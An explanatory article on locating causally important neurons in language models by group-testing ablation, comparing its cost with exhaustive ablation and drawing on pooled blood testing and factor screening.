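# Finding causally important neurons in a language model by group-testing ablation, and its cost compared with exhaustive ablation

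## Ablating neurons one at a time, and what it costs

Researchers use ablation to find out which parts of a neural network a behaviour depends on. They overwrite a part's value with something uninformative, rerun the network and check whether the behaviour still occurs. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Ablation gives evidence about causes because it intervenes in those computations, whereas some other work in the field only observes them.

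In a large language model, a few neurons may each break a behaviour, such as adding two numbers correctly, when a researcher switches them off. Testing every neuron separately will find them, but this takes tens of thousands of tests even in a small model. Group-testing ablation is a shortcut in which researchers switch neurons off in groups, discard the groups that change nothing, and split the rest until single neurons remain. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) ran both kinds of search on the same neurons in three open-weight models. Their comparison is the main evidence on what the shortcut saves and what it misses.

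### What counts as a neuron

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, carries one vector of numbers for each token of its text. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. In Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, it has 1,536 entries. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it twice. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's vector by itself. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer *i* is

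r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where *a* is the attention block's output and *m* is the MLP's output. The stream is therefore a running sum, and the model reads its prediction for the next token off the final total.

The MLP has an inside as well as an output. It expands the incoming vector into a longer list of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down to the width of the stream. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, write that last step as a weighted sum:

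m = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

Here hₙ is the activation of hidden unit *n*, and vₙ is a fixed vector learned in training. The unit adds hₙvₙ to the stream. Each layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units.

Most papers use "MLP neurons" to mean the hidden units. Sovrano and colleagues define a neuron more loosely, as one scalar activation in whichever part of the model the experimenter intervenes on, and they choose the coordinates of the MLP's output vector *m*. Switching off a hidden unit removes everything that unit writes, across all coordinates of the stream, while switching off a coordinate of *m* removes a single entry, to which every hidden unit in the layer may have contributed.

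The central experiment looks for important single neurons among MLP-output coordinates, which seem less promising than hidden units. The same search could also run on hidden units. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They looked for circuits, meaning small sets of parts that preserve a behaviour when the experimenter ablates everything else. Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP-output coordinates. The researchers suggest this is because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, which encourages meaningful features to line up with single units, while nothing similar encourages this in the output coordinates.

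### Switching a neuron off

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with a chosen value and then running the rest of the model as usual. The simplest value is zero, but zero can be far from the neuron's normal activation. If a neuron's activation is near 5 on every prompt, it carries almost no information about the particular prompt, yet setting it to zero gives later layers an input that may never have occurred in training. Replacing the activation with its mean over a set of prompts removes the variation between prompts and keeps the constant part. A refinement is to use a separate mean for each position in the text, since a neuron may behave differently on the first token of an answer than on the third.

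Another option is to replace the neuron's value with the one it took on a different prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use this method, usually called activation patching, in *AtP*. They run the model on a reference prompt with a different answer, save the activation, and insert it into the run under study. The inserted value is one the neuron actually produced, whereas it may never produce zero or a mean value. The choice of replacement value partly determines which neurons look important.

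In their main runs, Sovrano and colleagues use the mean by position, estimated from 256 prompts. They intervene only while the model generates the answer, which for arithmetic is at most six tokens. Their ablations therefore test whether a neuron matters for producing the answer after the model has read the prompt, and could miss a neuron that matters only during reading.

### From wrong sums to agonists

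Ablation nearly always changes the model's internal numbers a little, so experimenters must decide which changes count. Sovrano and colleagues label the model's behaviour on each prompt 1 or 0. Each arithmetic prompt has two whole numbers below 300 with an operator between them and an equals sign at the end, and the label is 1 if the model answers correctly. In their other main task, jailbreaking, the label is 1 if an attack prompt gets the model to give harmful help.

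They then sort the prompts by whether the intact model shows the behaviour. Prompts where it does (label 1) form the positive regime, where an ablation can only remove the behaviour, and the rest (label 0) form the negative regime, where an ablation can only make it appear. In arithmetic, that means breaking correct answers or repairing wrong ones. They search each regime separately, because a neuron that does one need not do the other. The size of a regime limits how much of the whole dataset an ablation can affect. For example, GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, solves only 2% of the arithmetic prompts, so even an ablation that broke every answer in its positive regime would affect 2% of the dataset.

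Suppose a model answers 64 sums correctly but gets 16 of them wrong when one neuron is ablated. The flip rate, the share of prompts whose label changes, is 16/64, or 0.25.

The actual measure has one more layer, because the pipeline that contains the search, MechaRule, looks for readable rules as well as neurons. It first learns a rule that helps to separate the model's successes from its failures, built from conditions such as "first operand divisible by 3". Within a regime, the prompts that match the rule form one slice and the remaining prompts form another. For a set of ablated neurons *A*, with flip rates δ₊(A) and δ₋(A) on the two slices, strength is the larger of the two:

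E(A) = max{δ₊(A), δ₋(A)}

Suppose the 64 sums above all match the rule, and 64 further sums do not. If the same ablation flips the answers to only 4 of the second set, the flip rates are 0.25 and 0.0625, and the strength is the larger of the two, 0.25. A neuron is an agonist if ablating it alone gives a strength of at least a threshold τ, set to 0.2 in the main experiments, so this neuron qualifies. If strength were instead the average over all 128 sums, it would be 20/128, or about 0.16, and the neuron would not qualify. Taking the maximum lets a neuron count as an agonist even if it matters for only one kind of prompt.

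Sovrano and colleagues treat 0.2 as a working threshold, high enough to exceed the small fluctuations in small samples and low enough to keep moderately weak effects. With 64 prompts in a slice, 12 flips (0.19) fall below the threshold and 13 (0.20) exceed it, so a single prompt can decide a borderline case.

### The bill for testing every neuron

The natural unit for measuring the computation is the intervention, which means ablating a chosen set of neurons together and evaluating the model on the test prompts. Exhaustive ablation, or brute force, uses one intervention for each candidate neuron. Qwen2-1.5B has 28 layers with 1,536 MLP-output coordinates each, so testing every coordinate takes 43,008 interventions. Sovrano and colleagues first apply a gradient-based filter to shorten the list of candidates, but in this model it left all 43,008.

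Each intervention runs on up to 64 prompts per slice, or 128 in all. Testing every neuron under one rule in one regime therefore requires the model to answer about 5.5 million prompts (43,008 × 128). The arithmetic experiments use the five best rules for each model. If the candidate list stayed the same, testing every neuron under five rules in both regimes would take 430,080 interventions and about 55 million answers, even though the model is tiny by current standards. The team completed the exhaustive runs for only one rule in each combination of task, model and regime that they compared.

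Interventions are a better unit than hours for comparing search methods, since hours depend on the hardware and on how many prompts it processes at once. Counting interventions also shows why testing neurons in groups might help. Overwriting 700 coordinates in a layer takes essentially the same run of the model as overwriting one, so a group of any size counts as one intervention.

The number of ablations grows quickly with larger models and finer-grained questions. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model released by Google DeepMind in 2022. They treat the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, whereas Sovrano and colleagues ablate a coordinate throughout the answer. Counting each neuron only once still leaves about 2.6 million. Each node needs its own forward pass, meaning one run of the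 model over the text. At a thousand passes per second, testing every node would take a month for this one prompt, and averaging over a set of prompts would multiply the number of passes again. Gradient methods can estimate all of these effects from a few passes, but less reliably.

### Why few neurons might matter

A search that discards whole groups of neurons saves work only if most groups contain no agonists. Only experiments can show whether agonists are that rare, and the first reasons to expect so came from work on hidden units.

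Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in Llama3-8B. They replaced each hidden unit's activation with its value from a different arithmetic problem and found that very few units had a large effect. The model could still do arithmetic when they kept only the 200 highest-effect units in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, and set the other units in those layers to their means. About 45% of the important units for each operator were unique to it.

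This is good evidence for sparsity but weaker evidence for agonists. In their account, each unit acts as a simple heuristic. One unit activates on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. The right answer gets the highest score because many of these small increases add up. When the team zeroed all the units belonging to one type of heuristic, accuracy on the prompts that heuristic covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Since removing a whole group of units leaves most answers correct, removing one unit should usually have a smaller effect.

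Work from 2026 extends the sparsity finding to other behaviours and much larger models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) traces addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 hidden units in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. The model uses them for plain sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas et al., 2026) covers six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in four domains, including language and formal reasoning. For each task, the researchers took the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest estimated importance and replaced their activations with values from an alternative input. Accuracy dropped by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, compared with 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The damage was large and fairly specific to the domain,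 but again it came from ablating many neurons together.

The broadest survey so far, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of at most 128 hidden units that recur across ten million ordinary prompts. A group explains a layer's contribution to a prediction if removing the group distorts the prediction and keeping it while zeroing nearly all the layer's other units preserves the prediction. On 10.3% of held-out prompts, some group passed this test for at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. It is hard to tell how many of the remaining prompts involve computation spread over many neurons and how many involve groups that the search failed to find.

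The team looked closely at two groups of MLP units. One group of six makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". With the rest of the MLP units in the relevant layers almost entirely switched off, the team removed members of this group in every combination and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities as KL divergence (zero means no change). Removing all six gave a divergence of 4.56, but removing any single one gave between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six present. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. One-at-a-time ablation would therefore find that copying unit but miss all six units of the "an" group, even though the model relies on them together.

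For MLP-output coordinates, the most direct evidence comes from the exhaustive run. In Qwen2-1.5B, Sovrano and colleagues found 38 agonists among the 43,008 coordinates in the positive arithmetic regime, or 0.09%, and 23 in the negative regime. Of the 38, 17 had a strength of at least 0.5, meaning that replacing one number per layer output spoiled at least half of the correct answers in a slice. These low counts are compatible with the finding that circuits built from output coordinates are much larger than those built from hidden units. A circuit has to include the many parts that each contribute a little, while an agonist has to do visible damage alone, so a behaviour can draw on thousands of coordinates even if only a few dozen can break it individually. The other 42,970 interventions in the positive-regime run tested neurons that fell below the threshold.

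## Group testing: finding a few positives among many with pooled tests

Group testing began in the 1940s, when the United States was screening army recruits for syphilis. Laboratory tests were expensive and, as in exhaustive ablation, the great majority came back negative. *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* (Dorfman, 1943) proposed mixing blood from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool with one test. If the result is positive, the laboratory tests each man separately.

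Suppose that a fraction p of the men have the disease, independently of one another, and that each pool contains n men. Every pool costs one test. With probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ it contains at least one infected man, and then it costs n more. The expected number of tests per man is therefore

1/n + 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When 1% of the men have syphilis, the best pool size is 11, which takes about 0.20 tests per man, 80% fewer than testing each man individually. When 15% have it, the best pool size is three and pooling saves 28% of the tests. When 30% have it, pooling saves only 1%.

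According to Dorfman, group testing saves work only if positives are rare and observing a group takes less work than observing its members separately. Ablation easily meets the second condition, since one intervention can cover any number of neurons. Dorfman also relied on the sensitivity of syphilis tests, which reacted even to heavily diluted antigen, so one infected sample was enough to turn a whole pool positive.

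*Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) defines the standard mathematical model, in which k of N items are positive. The model assumes that a test on a group comes back positive exactly when the group contains at least one positive item, with no noise or dilution. Groups of ablated neurons can break this rule, but the number of tests needed is easiest to work out when it holds.

One layer of Qwen2-1.5B has N = 1,536 MLP-output coordinates. Suppose that exactly k = 4 of them are agonists and that group tests follow the standard rule. With pools of size s, Dorfman's first round takes N/s tests. The second needs at most ks, when every positive lands in a different pool. The worst-case total is smallest when s = √(N/k), about 20 here, which gives roughly 2√(Nk), or 157 tests.

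### The fewest tests that could work

A counting argument shows how much better any method could do. There are C(N, k) ways to choose which k of the N items are positive, and a search that always succeeds must be able to tell all of them apart. Each test has two possible results, so T tests can produce at most 2ᵀ different sequences of results. If two sets of positives led to the same sequence, the searcher could not know which was the true one. So 2ᵀ must be at least C(N, k), which means

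T ≥ log₂ C(N, k)

There are about 231 billion ways to choose four agonists from 1,536 neurons. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 37.75, so no method can guarantee success with fewer than 38 tests. Accepting some risk of failure does not reduce the number of tests much. Aldridge and colleagues show that if every set of k positives among N items is equally likely, the chance of success with T tests is at most 2ᵀ/C(N, k). With 30 tests, that is less than half a percent.

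The bound assumes that the searcher knows k, that any set of k items could be the positive one, and that every test has two possible results. It does not assume the standard rule for groups, so it holds even when groups don't follow that rule. A search could beat the bound by using outside knowledge, such as that positives sit next to each other, or by using tests that return a number instead of a yes or no.

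C(N, k) lies between (N/k)ᵏ and (eN/k)ᵏ, so the bound, log₂ C(N, k), lies between k log₂(N/k) and k log₂(N/k) + 1.44k. In the example, those limits are 34.3 and 40.1. The bound rises by about one test per agonist when the number of neurons doubles, and it nearly doubles when the number of agonists doubles.

### Splitting positive groups

An adaptive search, which chooses each test based on earlier results, can come close to the bound. The basic procedure, binary splitting, starts by testing the whole set. If the result is positive, the searcher tests one half. If that half is positive, the search continues inside it. If it is negative, the other half must contain a positive, so the search moves there without testing it. Each of these tests halves the suspect group until one item remains.

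The searcher then removes that item and starts again on everything else. In the example, finding each agonist takes one opening test and up to 11 splits, and a final negative test confirms that none remain, for a total of at most 49 tests. In general, the search takes about k log₂ N tests plus a small multiple of k.

This is somewhat wasteful when there are many positives, because the opening tests on very large groups nearly always come back positive and so reveal little. Hwang's generalized binary splitting, published in 1972, starts with smaller groups. In a simple variant that Aldridge and colleagues describe, the searcher first divides the items into k subsets of size N/k, which contain one positive each on average, and applies binary splitting to each subset. The cost falls to

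k log₂(N/k) + O(k)

where O(k) stands for at most a constant multiple of k. This matches the counting bound except in that last term. For the example, the four subsets contain 384 neurons each. Every agonist costs at most ten tests, and every subset needs one negative test to finish, for a total of at most 44. Hwang's own version uses group sizes that are powers of two and updates N and k as the search proceeds.

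The upper bound needs stronger assumptions than the counting bound. Tests must be error-free, groups must follow the standard rule, and the searcher must be able to see each result before choosing the next test. A rough estimate of k helps the searcher choose the size of the first groups, but a bad estimate only leads to extra tests, not to mistakes.

When one half of a positive group tests negative, binary splitting saves a test by inferring that the other half is positive. A more cautious search, the halving tree, tests both halves of every positive group, so it does not depend on this inference. It also needs no estimate of k. The table shows the halving tree's worst case for the example.

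| Level | Neurons per group | Tests | Positive groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,536 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 768 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 384 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 192 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 96 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 48 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 24 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 or 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 11 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | | 79 | |

In the worst case, each quarter of the layer contains one agonist. From level 3 onwards, each level then has four positive groups to split, which takes eight tests. Groups of three split into a pair and a single neuron, so level 11 is needed only for agonists that fall in the pairs.

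The total of 79 is about twice the counting bound and about a twentieth of the 1,536 tests needed to test one at a time. Agonists that sit close together share most of their path down the tree, so the search takes 25 tests in the best case. It averages about 71 when their positions are random. All the tests on one level can run at the same time, so the search finishes in 12 rounds.

### Choosing all the pools in advance

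A non-adaptive design fixes every pool before the first test, so there is no waiting for earlier results. Each item appears in many overlapping pools. After the tests, the searcher rules out every item that appeared in a negative pool and declares the rest positive.

This is guaranteed to work only if, whichever k items are positive, every other item appears in at least one pool that contains none of them. A design with this property is called k-disjunct. It requires at least (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 or N tests, whichever is smaller, and the best general constructions use on the order of k² log N. For four agonists among 1,536 neurons, a standard argument using random pools, each including each neuron with probability 1/5, proves that a 4-disjunct design with 456 tests exists, though smaller ones may exist too.

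Most of this cost comes from insisting on certainty. Aldridge and colleagues show that if a small chance of error is acceptable, non-adaptive designs can approach the counting bound in large problems, provided that k grows no faster than about N to the power 0.41. Here are the worst-case costs for the example when the search has to succeed every time:

| Method | Tests |
|---|---:|
| One at a time | 1,536 |
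| Pools fixed in advance | 456 |
| Dorfman's two rounds | 157 |
| Halving tree, testing both halves | 79 |
| Repeated binary splitting | 49 |
| Binary splitting in four subsets | 44 |
| Counting bound | 38 |

Although other methods need fewer tests in theory, laboratories that pooled samples during the Covid-19 pandemic mostly used Dorfman's method, partly because it is simple and partly because each round of PCR testing was slow. Running one round of tests after another is easy with a language model, so adaptive methods are better suited to it.

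### When pooling stops paying

Pooling wastes tests when most groups are positive. A full halving tree over N items has N single items at the bottom and N − 1 groups above them, for 2N − 1 nodes in all. If every neuron in the example were an agonist, the tree would take 3,071 tests, almost twice as many as testing each neuron once.

The tree can need more tests than exhaustive ablation well before that. If k of the 1,536 neurons are agonists, with k between 129 and 256, its worst case is 511 + 6k tests. This exceeds 1,536 once k reaches 171, or about 11% of the layer. The agonists that Sovrano and colleagues found in Qwen2-1.5B made up 0.09% of the coordinates in the positive arithmetic regime, so density alone did not rule out pooling there.

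Other pooling methods can remain worthwhile at higher densities. *Revisiting nested group testing procedures* (2016) reproduces a two-item scheme from the mathematician Peter Ungar that shows where the limit lies. Suppose that each of two items is positive with probability p. Testing them separately takes two tests. The alternative is to test the pair first and stop if it is negative. If it is positive, the searcher tests one item. If that item is negative, the other must be positive and the search ends after two tests. If it is positive, the other item needs a third test. The expected number of tests is

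(1 − p)² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 2 + p × 3 = 1 + 3p − p²

This is less than 2 when p is below (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38. Ungar proved in 1960 that above this point no scheme needs fewer tests on average than individual testing, assuming that items are positive independently and with equal probability (recounted in Malinovsky and Albert, 2021, *Nested Group Testing Procedures for Screening*). Below this point, some form of pooling always helps, but finding the best form for general N was still an open problem when *The Optimality of a Nested Generalized Pairwise Group Testing Procedure* (2025) appeared.

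The cut-off changes slightly if the searcher knows the exact number of positives and wants to minimise the worst-case number of tests. Riccio and Colbourn proved that individual testing is optimal in this setting when at least 36.9% of the items are positive. The second edition of Aldridge and colleagues' book, from May 2026, still lists the conjecture that the true cut-off is one third.

Non-adaptive designs do much worse. If positives make up any fixed fraction of the items, however small, no non-adaptive design reliably finds them all in large problems with fewer than N tests. Some item will probably appear only in pools that also contain another positive item. Those pools all test positive whether or not the item itself is positive, so the results give no information about it.

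### Effects that come in degrees

Agonists differ from infected blood samples because an ablation's strength can take any value from 0 to 1. A threshold turns that strength into a yes or no, but many weak effects in one group could add up to a positive result, and effects in opposite directions could cancel out.

At the end of the 1943 paper, Dorfman considered tests that measure an amount instead of giving a yes or no. Suppose an inspector wants to reject chemical batches above a certain level of impurity. The impurity of a pool of n batches is their average, so each batch contributes only 1/n of its own impurity. To be sure of catching a single bad batch, the inspector must retest every pool whose impurity exceeds 1/n of the limit for one batch. With a limit of 5% and pools of ten, the threshold is 0.5%. Many of those retests will find nothing wrong. A higher threshold reduces retesting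 but lets some bad batches through, and pooling saves tests only if ordinary batches are far cleaner than the limit.

Factor screening is a closer analogue. Researchers who build computer simulations use it to find the few inputs, or factors, that have a large effect on a model's output, when the model may have hundreds. Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, note that it depends on factor sparsity, meaning that only a small proportion of inputs matter much. If many inputs matter, a small experiment may miss some of the important ones.

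Sequential bifurcation is a halving search for this problem. Bert Bettonvil developed it in a 1990 dissertation and later worked on it with Jack Kleijnen. In the basic version, which Bettonvil (1992), in *Factor Screening by Sequential Bifurcation*, describes, the output is a sum of separate effects:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_N x_N

Each input x is either 0 (low) or 1 (high), and its β is the change in output from switching it to high. The method assumes that the experimenter knows the direction of every effect. The experimenter can then choose which setting to call high so that no β is negative, which makes a group's total effect at least as large as any member's. If the total is below the threshold for importance, every member's effect is too, and the experimenter can discard the whole group.

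Because the outputs are numbers, the search can also use subtraction to reduce the number of runs. Let y(i) be the output when the first i inputs are high and the rest are low. With 128 inputs, the experimenter first measures y(0) and y(128), whose difference is the total effect of the inputs. One more run, y(64), is enough to calculate the effect of each half, which is y(64) − y(0) for the first and y(128) − y(64) for the second.

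In Bettonvil's example, only inputs 68, 113 and 120 matter, and the search finds them in 16 runs. An older version by Jacoby and Harrison, which runs each half separately, needs 29 runs. For 1,536 inputs with four important ones, Bettonvil's formulas give a maximum of 79 runs for the older version and 41 for the newer one, after rounding 1,536 up to 2,048.

Bettonvil also tried the method on a model of atmospheric carbon dioxide in 2100, with 281 inputs. After 80 runs, it had identified 32 inputs with effects above 5 parts per million. Conversions of temperate forest to farmland and grassland had some of the largest effects, and the experts on the model had largely overlooked them. The outputs were consistent with the assumption about directions except for one pair of runs, which broke the expected order by 0.54 parts per million.

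### Ericsson's supply chain

The best-documented application is a simulation of a supply chain for the telecommunications company Ericsson. Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Persson (2003), in *Finding the Important Factors in Large Discrete-Event Simulation*, looked for the factors with the largest effects on the supply chain's weekly cost. The largest of their three models had 92 factors, such as transport speeds, product demand and the share of items passing each quality check. Because the simulation was random, they ran each combination of settings five times and averaged the results.

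The average cost was about 4.0 million with every factor at its low setting and about 34.0 million with every factor at its high setting. The team then set the 79 factors under the company's control to high and left the 13 environmental factors low, which gave 9.3 million. Most of the increase therefore came from the environmental factors, and the team went on to split both groups. At one point the estimated total effect of 30 factors was slightly negative and far smaller than its standard error, so the team discarded all 30 together.

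After 21 scenarios, the team had a shortlist of 11 factors. The largest effect came from demand for one of Ericsson's fast-selling products, which the search had isolated after ten steps. At 40 minutes per run, 21 scenarios with five runs each take 70 hours. Changing one factor at a time would have taken 93 scenarios, including the baseline, and 310 hours.

The estimates above assume that effects add up, but if two factors interact, the effect of one depends on the setting of the other. To remove the bias from pairwise interactions, the researchers also ran each scenario with every high setting switched to low and every low setting to high, which doubled the number of scenarios. The shortlist still contained the same 11 factors, but their estimated effect sizes changed, so interactions were important in this model.

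Even with mirror scenarios, the search misses a factor that matters only in combination with another. The method assumes that no such factors exist, a condition known as strong heredity, but Woods and Lewis report evidence from industrial experiments that this assumption can fail. The search can also miss factors whose effects have unknown directions. If one factor raises the output by 10 and another lowers it by 10, a group containing both shows no effect and the search discards them. Kleijnen and colleagues recommend testing a factor individually if its direction is uncertain.

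The team also tested the factors it had discarded, using the model of Ericsson's supply chain as it then operated. It held the important factors at middle values and switched all the discarded ones from low to high together, which made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that the discarded factors have little combined effect, although two with opposite effects could have canceled each other out.

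### Controlling false alarms and misses

Random variation may lead a search to shortlist an unimportant factor or discard an important one. Kleijnen and colleagues used the same statistical cut-off at every step without adjusting for the number of tests, and left the overall chance of a correct classification for later research.

Using more runs for difficult decisions can reduce errors. *Factor screening for simulation with multiple responses* (Shi, Kleijnen and Liu, 2014) does this with a sequential probability ratio test, which determines as results come in whether a group needs more runs.

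Wan, Ankenman and Nelson (2003), in *Controlled Sequential Bifurcation*, go further and set explicit limits on both errors. The experimenter chooses two effect sizes. Effects up to Δ₀ are too small to matter, and effects of at least Δ₁ are too large to miss. The method then guarantees two things, provided that effects add up and the noise follows a normal distribution:

- For each factor with an effect of at most Δ₀, the chance of declaring it important is at most α.
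- For each test of a group whose total effect is at least Δ₁, the chance of a positive result is at least γ.

Each group test has up to two stages. The experimenter first makes a modest number of runs to estimate the group's effect and the noise. If the estimate is clearly above Δ₀, the group counts as important, and if it is clearly below, the experimenter discards the group. If the estimate is too close to Δ₀ to tell, the experimenter calculates how many runs a reliable decision requires, makes any remaining runs, and decides using the data from both stages. The required number of runs is proportional to the variance of the noise divided by (Δ₁ − Δ₀)², so halving the gap between the two effect sizes quadruples the number of runs.

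Wan and colleagues compared this controlled method with an earlier one by Cheng, which assumes that the noise is the same in every scenario. They used ten artificial factors and set α to 5%. In one experiment, every factor had an effect of Δ₀, so every detection was a false alarm. When the noise was large and varied between scenarios, Cheng's method raised false alarms for as many as half of the factors, while the controlled method stayed within 5%. When the noise was equal, the two methods detected important factors about equally well. Unequal noise is relevant to ablation because the sampling variance of a flip rate depends on the rate itself.

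A factor gets onto the shortlist only by passing a test on its own, so that test's limit on false alarms also applies to the factor. The guarantee against misses covers only one test at a time, but an important factor must pass every test on the way down. In a halving tree over 1,536 items, that can mean 12 tests. If each had exactly a 95% chance of keeping the factor and the tests were independent, the factor would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. The real chance may be higher, since large groups often contain several effects that add up.

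Woods and Lewis note that experimenters often consider misses worse than false alarms, because nobody investigates a factor after screening discards it. An experimenter could guarantee at least a 95% chance of keeping an important factor through all 12 tests by limiting the chance of a miss in each test to about 0.4%, but each test would then need more runs.

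## When a group of ablated neurons behaves like a pooled test

Dorfman's pools worked because one infected sample turned the whole pool positive, while a pool of healthy samples stayed negative. Groups of ablated neurons have to meet two similar conditions, and either can fail without the other. For a fixed regime and threshold τ, every group A that the search could test must satisfy:

- no masking: if A contains an agonist, then E(A) ≥ τ
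- separation: if A contains no agonist, then E(A) < τ

If there is no masking and separation holds, a group tests positive exactly when it contains at least one agonist. This is the standard rule of group testing, so the test counts for the halving tree also apply to neurons. Sovrano and colleagues assume there is no masking when they prove that their search reaches every agonist with high probability. They need separation only to limit the number of interventions.

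The conditions have to hold only for the groups in the search's own tree. For a layer of 1,536 neurons, the tree contains 3,071 groups, a tiny fraction of all possible groups, so whether a search succeeds may depend on how it splits the layer.

### Lost agonists and wasted interventions

If an agonist with a strength of 0.4 belongs to a group with a strength of only 0.1, the search discards the group and never tests the agonist alone. In a layer of 1,536 neurons, each agonist belongs to 10 or 11 larger groups on the way down the tree. Masking in any one of them is enough to lose the agonist, so recall depends on there being no masking.

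Separation keeps the search from wasting interventions on groups that contain no agonists. When it fails, the search splits such a group, tests both halves, and continues until the subgroups test negative. At worst, it tests and rejects each neuron in the group individually, but the final list is still correct.

The list stays correct only because the search tests both halves of every positive group. Binary splitting can skip a test by inferring its result, but without separation that inference can be wrong, and the procedure could report a neuron it never tested alone.

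Misleading results add far fewer interventions when they are confined to large groups near the top of the search tree than when they extend to small groups near the bottom. Suppose a layer of 1,536 neurons contains no agonists, but every group of 96 or more tests positive while smaller groups test negative. The search then stops after 63 interventions. If groups as small as six also test positive, it takes 1,023 interventions, two-thirds as many as exhaustive ablation.

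### The union-of-flips model

Sovrano and colleagues suggest a simple model of group effects. Let Fⱼ be the set of prompts whose outcome changes when neuron j alone is ablated. In the union-of-flips model, ablating a group changes the outcome of every prompt that at least one member flips by itself, and of no others. The flip rate of group A on a slice is then

δ(A) = share of the slice's prompts that belong to Fⱼ for at least one j in A

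Suppose a slice has 64 prompts. Ablating neuron *a* flips 32 of them, ablating neuron *b* flips 24, and 16 prompts are in both sets. Ablating both neurons flips 32 + 24 − 16 = 40 prompts, a rate of 0.625, although the separate rates of 0.5 and 0.375 add up to 0.875. Adding a neuron *c* that flips 20 of the same 40 prompts leaves the group's rate at 0.625, even though *c* is an agonist with a rate of 0.31 by itself.

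In this model, group effects are monotone. Adding a neuron never lowers them, because it cannot remove prompts from the union. This is true on both slices, so it is also true of strength, which is the larger of the two rates. A group is therefore at least as strong as its strongest member, so masking cannot occur. The effects also saturate, because each new neuron adds only the prompts that the others have not already flipped.

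The model does not guarantee separation. Thirteen neurons that each flip a different one of the 64 prompts have individual strengths of 0.016, but together they flip 13 prompts, enough to pass a threshold of 0.2. If all thirteen flip the same fragile prompt, the group's strength stays at 0.016. Overlap between weak neurons therefore reduces the number of tests the search needs.

The union model seems better suited to the positive regime, where an ablation only has to break something. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe circuits as combinations of logic gates. In an AND gate, a later part of the language model needs all of its inputs, so removing one does the same damage as removing them all. If a correct answer depends on several neurons in this way, they are all agonists, and ablating any of them flips the same prompts, which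 the union model allows.

In the negative regime, an ablation has to turn a wrong answer into a right one, which requires the rest of the computation to still work. A neuron whose removal repairs errors may be in the same group as one whose removal ruins all arithmetic. Ablating both leaves the wrong answers wrong, so the group tests negative and the test misses the first neuron. This may partly explain why the search recovered a smaller share of the agonists in the negative regime.

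### Overtopping in Qwen2-7B

Sovrano and colleagues use the term overtopping for groups in which one or a few neurons account for most of the effect. To measure it, they compare the group with its strongest small subgroup. For a group A with a strength above zero and a maximum subgroup size m, the ratio is

Dom_m(A) = max E(B) / E(A), over all subgroups B of A with 1 to m neurons

They call a group (m, ρ)-overtopped if this ratio is at least ρ. If the slice with *a* and *b* determines the strengths, the pair has strength 0.625 and its stronger neuron has strength 0.5, so the ratio for m = 1 is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

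If the ratio for single neurons never exceeds 1, every group is at least as strong as each of its members, so the no-masking condition holds. If the ratio is never below ρ, a group without agonists must have a strength below τ/ρ, because its strongest neuron is below τ. With τ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8, that limit is 0.25, so the separation condition can fail only by a narrow margin. However, a high ratio can also result from masking. For example, if a group with a strength of 0.1 masks an agonist with a strength of 0.4, the ratio is 4.

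The table shows six groups from the arithmetic experiments on Qwen2-7B, a larger version of Qwen2-1.5B. The flip rates are calculated from the accuracies that Sovrano and colleagues report after each ablation. The rate for the slice that matches the rule comes first.

| Group | Regime | Flip rates | Strength | Best neuron | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Layer 4, 475 neurons | positive | 0.99, 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
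| Layer 4, half with 238 | positive | 1.00, 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Layer 4, half with 237 | positive | 0.16, 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Layer 26, 231 neurons | positive | 0.04, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Layer 26, 860 neurons | positive | 0.85, 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Layer 12, 237 neurons | negative | 0.35, 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.83 |

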